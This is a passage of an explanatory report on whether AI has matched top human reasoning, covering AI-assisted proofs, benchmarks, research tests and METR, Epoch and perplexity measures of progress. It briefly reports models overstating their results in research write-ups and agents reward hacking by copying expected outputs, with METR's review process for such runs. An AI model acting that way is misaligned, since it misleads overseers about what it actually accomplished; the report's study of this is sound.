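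$$\text{puzzles where at least } 1-\varepsilon \text{ of the constraints can hold}\quad\text{from}\quad\text{puzzles where at most } \delta \text{ can}$$

A problem is "NP-hard" if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The conjecture matters because it determines how well fast algorithms can approximate many other problems. For example, an algorithm from the 1990s splits any network into two groups with at least about 87.8% of the maximum possible number of links between them. Guaranteeing a noticeably higher percentage is now known to be NP-hard.

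The comparison here is with about two decades of work by complexity theorists, including Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that she said the proof contains a completely new construction.

On October 26 OpenAI released a refutation by its AI, with a machine-checked proof, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which most of the field had assumed was true. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for $n$ variables meets a list of conditions, each involving up to three of them. Trying every combination takes $2^n$ steps, and the hypothesis was that, for some constant $c>0$, every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on the worst inputs. The new algorithm takes $2^{o(n)}$ steps, so the exponent eventually drops below any fixed fraction of $n$. The number of steps can still be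 enormous, so the question of P versus NP remains open.

Anthropic says in its own refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Alpöge contributed to the Riemann result, though how to divide the credit for it is unsettled.

People as well as software judged the physics result. Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and physicists have calculated with it for half a century without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that it is, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). This case comes closest to Feigenbaum's elite judge, although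 the experts knew whose work they were reading. The result is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

The committee also complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on. A similar but louder argument had followed OpenAI's announcement in September that it had solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports rumours about where the Navier–Stokes proof came from, all of which OpenAI denied.

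Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, released closely related results at about the same time, also with significant AI input. Tao (2026), a Fields medallist, explains that they extended an approach by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The approach builds a flow in stages by adding small, rapid ripples, and the slower parts of the flow amplify each ripple exponentially until it dominates. The AI helped push a human strategy further than its inventors had. Human mathematicians often do the same with each other's strategies, so this doesn't count against the AI's reasoning, but saying "AI solved it" omits some of the people responsible.

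### What mathematicians make of the ideas

A proof can be correct without teaching anyone anything. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) sorts three AI-assisted proofs by how well people have "digested" them. The first, about the Euler equations for fluids without friction, is a readable paper. The second, about the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force, is readable in principle and follows one of the routes experts expected, but still needs a proper write-up. The third, about the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, is the least digested. On a very early look, it seemed to Tao to use the full power of the Langlands programme, a network of deep links between number theory and other fields.

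Buzzard was blunter about Riemann, saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", according to McBurnett. Marcus doubts that the proof is technically innovative, partly because it supposedly runs to 250,000 pages, but that number was a joke. According to Landymore, Alpöge later admitted that the proof is about 60,000 pages long and that most of those pages are probably unnecessary.

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede consider this disqualifying. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they define a proof as something people can share, understand and gain insight from, and say that the AI proofs have delivered none of these things. The definition seems too strict, since most mathematicians will now use the Riemann hypothesis as a theorem, but it partly describes what the best mathematicians do. Feigenbaum's judge asks for explanations, so a candidate who replied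 with 17 million lines of code would soon be identified as the AI.

The objection also fits some results much better than others. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the 3-SAT refutation, so they had clearly understood the idea. Experts have also read and understood the AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing. Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians could do many new things with the "clever new ideas" in the October papers once they understood them.

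Some of the obscurity comes from bad writing. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a complaint that most of the October papers were hard to read, even for experts, and a report that "Lance" asked Claude for a better version of the Unique Games paper and got one.

The one direct comparison with a human on the same theorem is with Alessandro Masullo, who had been working on the Riemann hypothesis without AI for over a decade and had a readable 940-page draft. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the draft on the day of Alpöge's announcement, a year earlier than planned. Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it with the help of AI models. The comparison is harsh because the draft was unfinished, but it did have gaps, whereas the AI-assisted proof was complete, though unreadable.

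Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, concludes that AI has overtaken humans in arguably their most difficult mental endeavour. That looks right for proving theorems that someone else has stated, subject to the uncertainty about Alpöge's share, but the best humans are still better at explaining why a theorem is true.

### Tests that AI now tops

Benchmark results are similar, though the human standards are weaker. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. It also solved the last remaining problem in the tier that no AI had solved, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated. The benchmark grades answers against a key, so the score doesn't measure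 the quality of the working.

The International Mathematical Olympiad tests the world's best school pupils on writing proofs. Several AI systems scored 42 out of 42 in July, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026).

ARC-AGI-3 measures AI against ordinary people. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules by acting, and humans can solve all of them. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Mowshowitz quotes the verified GPT-6.2 scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The 100% score is relevant to what AI can be made to do, but 70.3% is closer to how well the model handles an unfamiliar task without a specially adapted setup.

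In forecasting, AI is compared with people who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and both are scored against what actually happens. The probable tie that de Neufville reported and the results of this summer's tournament both suggest that AI and these forecasters have roughly equal average scores, and neither shows AI clearly ahead.

### Mistakes that give the AI away

A model that proves theorems can still fail at questions most people find easy. Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 such questions in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), starting from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

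A drop of that size need not mean that the models understand less than they seem to. If a model has a 97% chance on each try, and its slips are random, then its chance of getting five tries in a row right is

$$0.97^5\approx 0.86$$

The five is only for illustration, and real errors cluster on particular questions. An error rate that looks negligible on one try can be a nuisance for anyone who relies on the model every day. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure how well a model can perform and hide how badly it can do.

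Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than with text. Since the exam starts from known failures, it does not estimate how often models make mistakes in normal use. But a good parity test should count these errors separately. A judge trying to identify an AI mathematician would probably learn more by asking it several times about a cluttered picture than by asking about mathematics.

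### Research that experts turned down

AI also does worse on open-ended research. Epoch AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented and the models had not seen. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's measured improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, which is arguably worse than the low scores because it would have misled a reader who didn't have the measurements. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

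In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work and had the original authors, a stricter kind of judge, assess the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. The authors had already answered the questions themselves, so they may have been hard on different answers. Two questions is also a tiny sample. If the agents' true success rate were $p$, they would fail twice with probability $(1-p)^2$, which stays above 5% for any $p$ up to about 78%. The study is useful mainly for showing that the agents failed at the research and not the programming.

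Software is useful for this comparison because automatic tests and human reviewers can judge the same work. METR, an independent evaluator, examined AI-written code changes that had passed the automatic tests of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. According to the summary in its *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half. METR warns against treating this as a fixed limit, because agents might do better with more guidance or feedback.

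The coding company Cognition has since built a benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, around the maintainer's decision to accept or reject a change. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. This score isn't comparable with METR's figure of about half, because METR counted only changes that had already passed the tests, and Cognition's tasks are different and newer. Maintainers also reject plenty of human work, so neither figure measures how far AI is from the best programmers. Both show that a skilled reader finds faults that a test suite misses.

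Outside research and code, AI's record is even more uneven. Planned Obsolescence reviewed ten predictions about AI in August, so some details may be out of date. Agents could finish a Pokémon game, but they were well below a top player at Slay the Spire, a card game in which one defeat ends the run. With a harness built for the game, they won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and 0 of 21 two levels up. The author judged that AI was far from being able to organise a hundred-guest wedding and that agents still wrote poorly.

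### What separates the strong fields from the weak ones

The explanation that fits best is that AI excels where it can check its own work cheaply. One reason is training, since reinforcement learning needs a checker to hand out rewards. The other applies while the model is working, and some arithmetic shows how strong it is. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, and Lean catches every failure. After 300 attempts the chance of at least one valid proof is

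$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 95\%$$

Now suppose an agent planning a wedding gets each step right 99% of the time, but cannot tell when it has made a mistake and cannot undo anything. Its chance of completing 300 steps without a mistake is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. The agent is likely to fail even though it is right far more often than the mathematics model, which succeeds because only its best attempt counts. In much ordinary work, the result depends on the worst step instead.

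METR's study is good evidence for this, because it holds the work fixed and changes only the judge. Other cases fit less neatly.

| Task | Can the AI cheaply check its work before answering? | Mainly text? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open problems, with Lean | Yes | Yes | Beats all earlier human attempts on some |
| Forecasting | No, the outcome comes later | Yes | About level with skilled forecasters |
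| Changes to software | Partly, through tests | Yes | Maintainers turn down about half of those that pass |
| Inventing a training method | Yes, but every check is an experiment | Yes | 15% and 2% of the human gain |
| Unpublished research questions | No | Yes | The original authors rejected both results |
| Slay the Spire | Only after the run is over | Yes | Well below a top player |
| Easy questions about pictures | No | No | Most of the errors on Humanity's First Exam |

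Forecasting is the clearest exception. AI forecasts about as well as skilled people, even though neither can test possible answers before choosing one. This may be because humans are not very good at forecasting either. Luck heavily affects even the best forecasters' results, which leaves less room for a gap to show.

In the training-method test, the models could measure how well each idea worked, but each measurement took time and money, so they could not make thousands of attempts and keep the best one. This apparent exception in the other direction fits the explanation if "checkable" means that many attempts can be checked quickly and at little expense. The explanation would be in doubt if models kept failing at invention even once experiments took almost no time or money.

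The division between text and vision explains most of the errors on Humanity's First Exam but few of the other weak results in the table, nearly all of which involve text or code. ARC-AGI-3 is a partial exception because people see its environments as visual puzzles, but software can pass the grids of coloured cells to a model as numbers. A model may reason well about a scene once something else has turned it into symbols.

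People set the problem in every row of the table, including the rows where AI did badly, so the common claim that AI can solve problems but not choose them does not explain the pattern. The claim may still be true, but these tests mostly leave out the skill of choosing problems. Good mathematicians choose problems partly for what they will learn from the attempt. Before the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) pointed out that the problem matters less for its practical use than for the advances that work on it can set off, and warned that an AI-generated solution could spoil it for that purpose.

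One case suggests that models have some ability to choose their own research problems. A staff member asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis in the summer, and when it failed, it turned to a related problem. The hypothesis says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line, and Claude raised the share that mathematicians can prove are there from 41.6% to 67.2%. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT treats this as a sign that AI is doing interesting research and not just solving the problems people give it. Still, the new problem was close to the old one and mathematicians already cared about it, so this is far from founding a field.

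## How the rate of AI improvement is measured

A proof or an exam score shows how good AI is when it is tested. Judging the claim that AI will soon match the best human reasoning also requires knowing how fast AI is improving. Measuring that rate requires a scale that works for both a weak model from 2023 and a strong one from 2026. Ordinary benchmarks do this poorly because they saturate once models score near the maximum, and because nobody can say whether going from 5% to 50% was a bigger step than going from 50% to 95%.

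Researchers mainly use three measures that avoid the ceiling on benchmark scores. METR's time horizon expresses task difficulty in hours of human work, capability indices combine many benchmarks into one scale, and log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text rather than how it performs on tasks. Their results for 2026 differ on whether progress has sped up.

### METR's time horizon

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeed. If one expert needs one hour and another needs four,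 the task counts as $\sqrt{1\times 4}=2$ hours long.

AI agents then attempt the same tasks, with six independent runs at each, and software scores the results. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures against the logarithm of task length. The curve can be written as

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a human expert time $t$. At $t=h$ the chance is exactly one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The other number, $\beta$, sets how quickly the chance drops as tasks get longer.

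We can work out a typical $\beta$ from the paper that introduced the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It found that models' 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than their 50% horizons. For $p$ to be 0.8 at $t=h/5$, we need $5^\beta=4$, which gives $\beta\approx 0.86$. A model with a two-hour horizon and this $\beta$ would have the following chances:

| Length of task for a human expert | Chance that the model succeeds |
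|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 99% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The top row is only inferred from the curve. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. Still, the row shows why a "two-hour horizon" doesn't mean that a model can be trusted with two hours of work.

The horizon measures task difficulty, though people also misread it as the time an agent can keep working by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Success varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it first measured at about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes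 and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A long task must also be one coherent piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Debugging a complicated system is closer to what METR means by a long task, since each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

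### How fast the horizon doubles

METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height, and fits a straight line:

$$\log_2 h(t)=\log_2 h_0+\frac{t-t_0}{D}$$

Here $h_0$ is the horizon at a starting date $t_0$, and $D$ is the doubling time. For example, OpenAI's o3 has a horizon of 121 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released just over seven months later, has a horizon of 320 minutes. That is 1.4 doublings, or about one every five months.

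The full fits use more models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table gives the doubling times before and after this update, with METR's confidence intervals where it published them. The last column converts the new doubling times into growth per year.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
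|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17 times |

(The new figure for the whole period still uses old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not test again. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting method, so later figures may differ slightly from these.)

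Doubling times get shorter as the starting date gets later, which suggests acceleration, though a shorter period also contains fewer models. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days mainly because METR changed the tasks. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 57% and 35%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the line steeper, even though the models are the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It considers them an improvement overall, which may be right, but the measured growth rate still depends partly on which tasks are used.

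Errors in the human times affect the rate less. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, which moves the line up without changing its slope. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable. METR ignores people who tried a task and failed, and including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

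The rate would be wrong if the error grew with task length. This could happen, for example, if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, as ErnestScribbler suggests it may have. Their times would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and the horizons of the newest models would be too low. METR has not published the data needed to check this.

### Models too good for the tasks

The estimates for the best models were wide even before models outgrew the tasks. Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes has an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The top is 4.3 times the bottom, or 2.1 doublings, which is about nine months of progress at the rate since 2023. Two models released half a year apart can therefore easily have overlapping intervals.

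Tasks that take people eight hours or more matter most for measuring the newest models, but they have the fewest measurements of people. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 of these tasks, up from 14, and METR timed people on only 5 of them. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Timing people on such long tasks is expensive because it means paying several specialists to spend days on the same problem, and some of them will fail.

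Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours. METR added that this was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. In May it put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A model's horizon is the task length at which its success rate drops to one half, and estimating it requires some failures. A model that succeeds at nearly every task provides too few to reliably distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 100.

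Cheating makes the far end of the scale even less certain. An agent can sometimes get credit without doing the task, for example by finding and copying the expected output. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag possible cases, and several people review the flagged runs before METR finalizes the scores.

An invented case shows how much these decisions can matter. Suppose an agent appears to succeed at half of the 16-hour tasks, but reviewers decide that one in five of those successes was illegitimate. Its true success rate is then 40%. With the same $\beta$ of 0.86, the horizon is

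$$h=16\times\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^{1/0.86}\approx 10\text{ hours}$$

Throwing out a fifth of the successes shortens the time horizon by more than a third. Reviewers who disagree about what counts as cheating can therefore get quite different results from the same runs.

METR released a larger update on November 20. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but results were worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none of them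 useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This fits the pattern in the comparisons with top humans, where AI did best when it could easily check its work. Most of METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that software can check, and AI performed much worse on the "messier" ones in the original paper. METR has since found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons. The growth rate may therefore apply across kinds of work better than the time horizons do.

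The parity claim is about the best human reasoners, but METR doesn't time them. It times skilled experts who don't know the project behind each task, and compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. A long time horizon shows that an AI can do what such a person could do given the time. Some problems, such as finding a new theory of physics, can't be solved just by adding more hours of competent work, so they don't correspond to any time horizon.

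### Capability indices

An index starts from existing benchmark scores. Scores from different years are hard to compare because the models have rarely taken the same tests. By the time a new model appears, the old tests are too easy to be worth running. Education researchers solved the same problem for pupils who sit different exams by using item response theory, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together.

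In its simplest form, the chance that model $m$ gets a question on benchmark $j$ right depends on its ability $\theta_m$ minus the difficulty $b_j$:

$$P(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-b_j)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty gets half of the questions right. A model one unit above the difficulty gets 73% right, and a model two units above gets 88%. Fuller versions multiply the difference between ability and difficulty by a slope for each benchmark, because some benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others.

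Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a middle one scores 88%, which makes the middle model two units better. On a hard benchmark, the middle model scores 12% and a new one scores 50%, so the new model is another two units better. The new model is therefore four units better than the old one, though they have no test in common. With dozens of benchmarks and models, the results never agree this neatly, so a computer searches for the model abilities and benchmark difficulties that best fit all the scores.

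Nothing in the formula fixes the zero point, and the units can be stretched, so someone has to choose a scale. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, the best-known index of this kind, has GPT-5 at exactly 150. These are the scores of some models that led the index after that, from a table by Epoch AI:

| Model | Released | Score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | none |
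| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |

Among later models, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-6 Astra 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The best score rose 16 points in the roughly 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or about 15 points a year.

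That number is imprecise. The rate from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro is 16.5 points a year, but given the uncertainty in GPT-5.5 Pro's score alone, it could be anywhere from about 13 to 21. The two- and four-point gaps between the autumn models are also small compared with their intervals, which extend about three points each way. A model's score can also change after it has been calculated, because it depends on the whole set of results used in the calculation. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, has 153.1 in the table above and 154.0 in another of Epoch's tables.

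The index's units have no natural meaning. A model at 165 isn't 10% more capable than one at 150, and no score marks the level of the best human reasoners. The index can show that progress was faster in one year than in another only if a point means the same thing at both ends of the scale. Whether it does depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

A single ability score also hides differences in what models are good at. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. The order of the two models therefore depends on the mix of tests. An index that adds more mathematics benchmarks while companies are training hard on mathematics will show faster progress.

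The line of best scores also combines models from different companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Epoch AI found that the best score started rising 90% faster in April 2024, which by nostalgebraist's account was mostly due to OpenAI's models.

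METR's November update uses its own measure of this type, the METR Capability Index. Neither index shows a change of pace in early 2026, according to METR, as reported in Techkoll's Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Judging by the indices alone, progress this year has been fast, but at about the same pace as the year before.

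### Log-perplexity for a four-word sentence

The third measure does without questions and scoring rules, since it depends only on how well a base model predicts held-out text. For a text of $T$ tokens, the log-perplexity is

$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Raschka illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The example below treats each word as one token and uses invented model probabilities.

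| Word | Probability, given the words before it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| like | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The last column adds up to 10.13, and dividing by four gives a log-perplexity of 2.53. Undoing the logarithm gives $e^{-2.53}\approx 0.08$, the geometric mean of the four probabilities, so on average the model gave the right word a chance of about 8%. The perplexity is $e^{2.53}\approx 12.6$, which is the same uncertainty as a choice among 12 or 13 equally likely words.

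A fall of $\Delta$ in log-perplexity multiplies the average probability a model assigns to the right token by $e^{\Delta}$, whatever the starting level.

Pachocki treats predicting text and compressing it as the same skill, because software that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. The sentence takes about 3.65 bits per word to store. No model can reduce that number to zero, because someone who begins with "I really like" could go on to mention coffee, and no amount of intelligence can rule that out. Loss therefore has a minimum, though nobody knows what it is, and equal reductions should get harder to achieve as models approach it.

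### OpenAI's record of 13 models

On November 22, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of the 13 base models it has trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from its own code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the results, with a breakpoint in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. They left out of the fit an internal OpenAI model that also appears on the chart.

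In terms of average token probability, these rates are

$$e^{0.022}-1\approx 2\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad e^{0.156}-1\approx 17\%$$

a year. Suppose a model's average probability for the right token of code is 50%. A year of progress at the old rate would bring it to 51%, and a year at the new rate to 58%. For a file of a thousand tokens, the annual saving in storage goes from about 32 bits to about 225.

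The steep line covers about nine months and falls by nearly 0.12, while the flat line falls by less than 0.09 over the four years from 2022 through 2025. The steep line's drop is large, but a slope over nine months depends heavily on where one places the break and how one fits the lines. Techkoll reports that METR now puts the speed-up at roughly four to ten times, depending on the fit.

Researchers disagree about what caused the jump. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the website LessWrong, argues that public information explains most of it. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used the computing power that had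 built up. The dates are consistent with this account, since about five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months.

GPT-4.5's log-perplexity supports this, since thezvi notes that it was similar to GPT-5.5's. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, came out in early 2025, and GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026. So part of the steep fall only brought OpenAI back to a level it had reached a year earlier, though probably with a model that was cheaper to run.

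If gw is right, the flat years were unusually slow and faster improvement in 2026 made up for them, so neither 2% nor 17% describes OpenAI's underlying rate well. The fitted lines fall by about 0.2 from 2022 to November 2026, an average of 4% to 5% a year.

The shape may also come partly from the measurement. According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned about this, and OpenAI admits that there is little held-out data. Another concern is the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change.

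For example, suppose a different tokenizer splits "chocolate" in the chocolate sentence into "choc" and "olate", and the model is certain of "olate" once it has seen "choc". The model predicts the sentence as well as before, but the total of 10.13 is now spread over five tokens instead of four, so the log-perplexity drops from 2.53 to 2.03. GPT-4o's tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to cut text into fewer, longer tokens, which raises the log-perplexity. Without a correction, GPT-4o and later models would look worse than they were. That could make 2022–2025 look too flat, but it would not produce a sudden fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

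The choice of text is a more serious problem. A company that puts more code into its training data will get a lower loss on code, even if its models improve at nothing else. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025 by training small models on different combinations of them. They used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of loss on a fixed text, because the models had learned from different data. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If something similar holds for large models, much of what changed between OpenAI's 13 models was the data, and loss on a fixed text is least reliable as a measure of improvement when the training data changes.

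The remaining explanation is that pretraining really is improving faster. The best evidence for this came on December 4, when Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a response to Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on common limits based partly on loss. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The difference may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

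The two companies used different texts, so the levels of their curves are not directly comparable, but the change of pace within each is still informative. Anthropic's curve also sped up, which neither a quirk of OpenAI's held-out code nor OpenAI's two years of slow progress would explain, so some real acceleration seems likely. But Anthropic's record also suggests that much of the factor of seven comes from how slowly OpenAI was moving before, and that the industry as a whole has sped up by much less.

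### Why loss and the indices disagree

Loss doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining, which can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 with nearly equal pretraining losses. GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149, a difference of almost a year and a half of progress at the recent pace of 15 points a year. METR's horizons differ even more, at about 5 minutes for GPT-4o and 2 hours for o3. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

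Kaplan says the same of Anthropic's models. According to Techkoll, Kaplan found that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capabilities, as measured by the Epoch index and in other ways, but hardly changed the loss. He still considers loss an excellent research tool because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It would be less useful as an official limit. Lorica summarises Anthropic's argument that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. Models would then keep improving in ways that loss does not measure.

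That explains how capabilities can rise while loss stays flat, as happened in 2024 and 2025. In 2026, OpenAI's loss fell several times faster than before, but the indices kept rising at their old pace. If better prediction makes models more capable, the indices should have sped up too.

In a December 5 note that Techkoll describes, METR researchers offered an explanation: they think models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem. A model that is good at this can try an approach, detect that it fails, and start again. One that is bad at it repeats itself or drifts from the problem, and gains little from writing more. Progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. The balance between base model quality and this skill has varied over time in OpenAI's models. Both indices let models use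 output tokens flexibly, so the scores reflect the combined effect.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the index rises 15 points in each of two years. In the first year, 13 points come from better use of tokens and 2 from better prediction through pretraining. In the second, 5 come from tokens and 10 from prediction. The index rises at a constant rate even though pretraining contributes five times as much in the second year.

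METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that gets less review than its reports. It is plausible, but the two changes would have to cancel out fairly closely for the indices to show no break. Noise may be part of the explanation, since intervals of ±3 points could hide a modest change of pace over nine months.

If METR's hypothesis is right, scores on tests that limit how much a model can write should follow loss more closely than the indices do. There is a hint of this from 2024, when reasoning models arrived and OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI looked for a speed-up around then in four measures and found it in three. The fourth measure used WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The benchmark doesn't cap reasoning, so it is only a rough substitute for running OpenAI's models from 2025 and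 2026 on the same problems with the same small token limit, which would test the hypothesis directly.

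## How to project a recent rate forward, and how projections fail

The claim that AI will "soon" match the best human reasoning is vague without a date, which people usually estimate by projecting a measured rate of progress forward. A careful forecaster chooses a measure and a period, fits several kinds of curve, and tests each on models released later. The forecaster then defines what would count as matching the best human reasoning, and examines what has driven the rate and whether it can continue. Most of these choices can move the date by months or years.

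### From 12 hours to a working year

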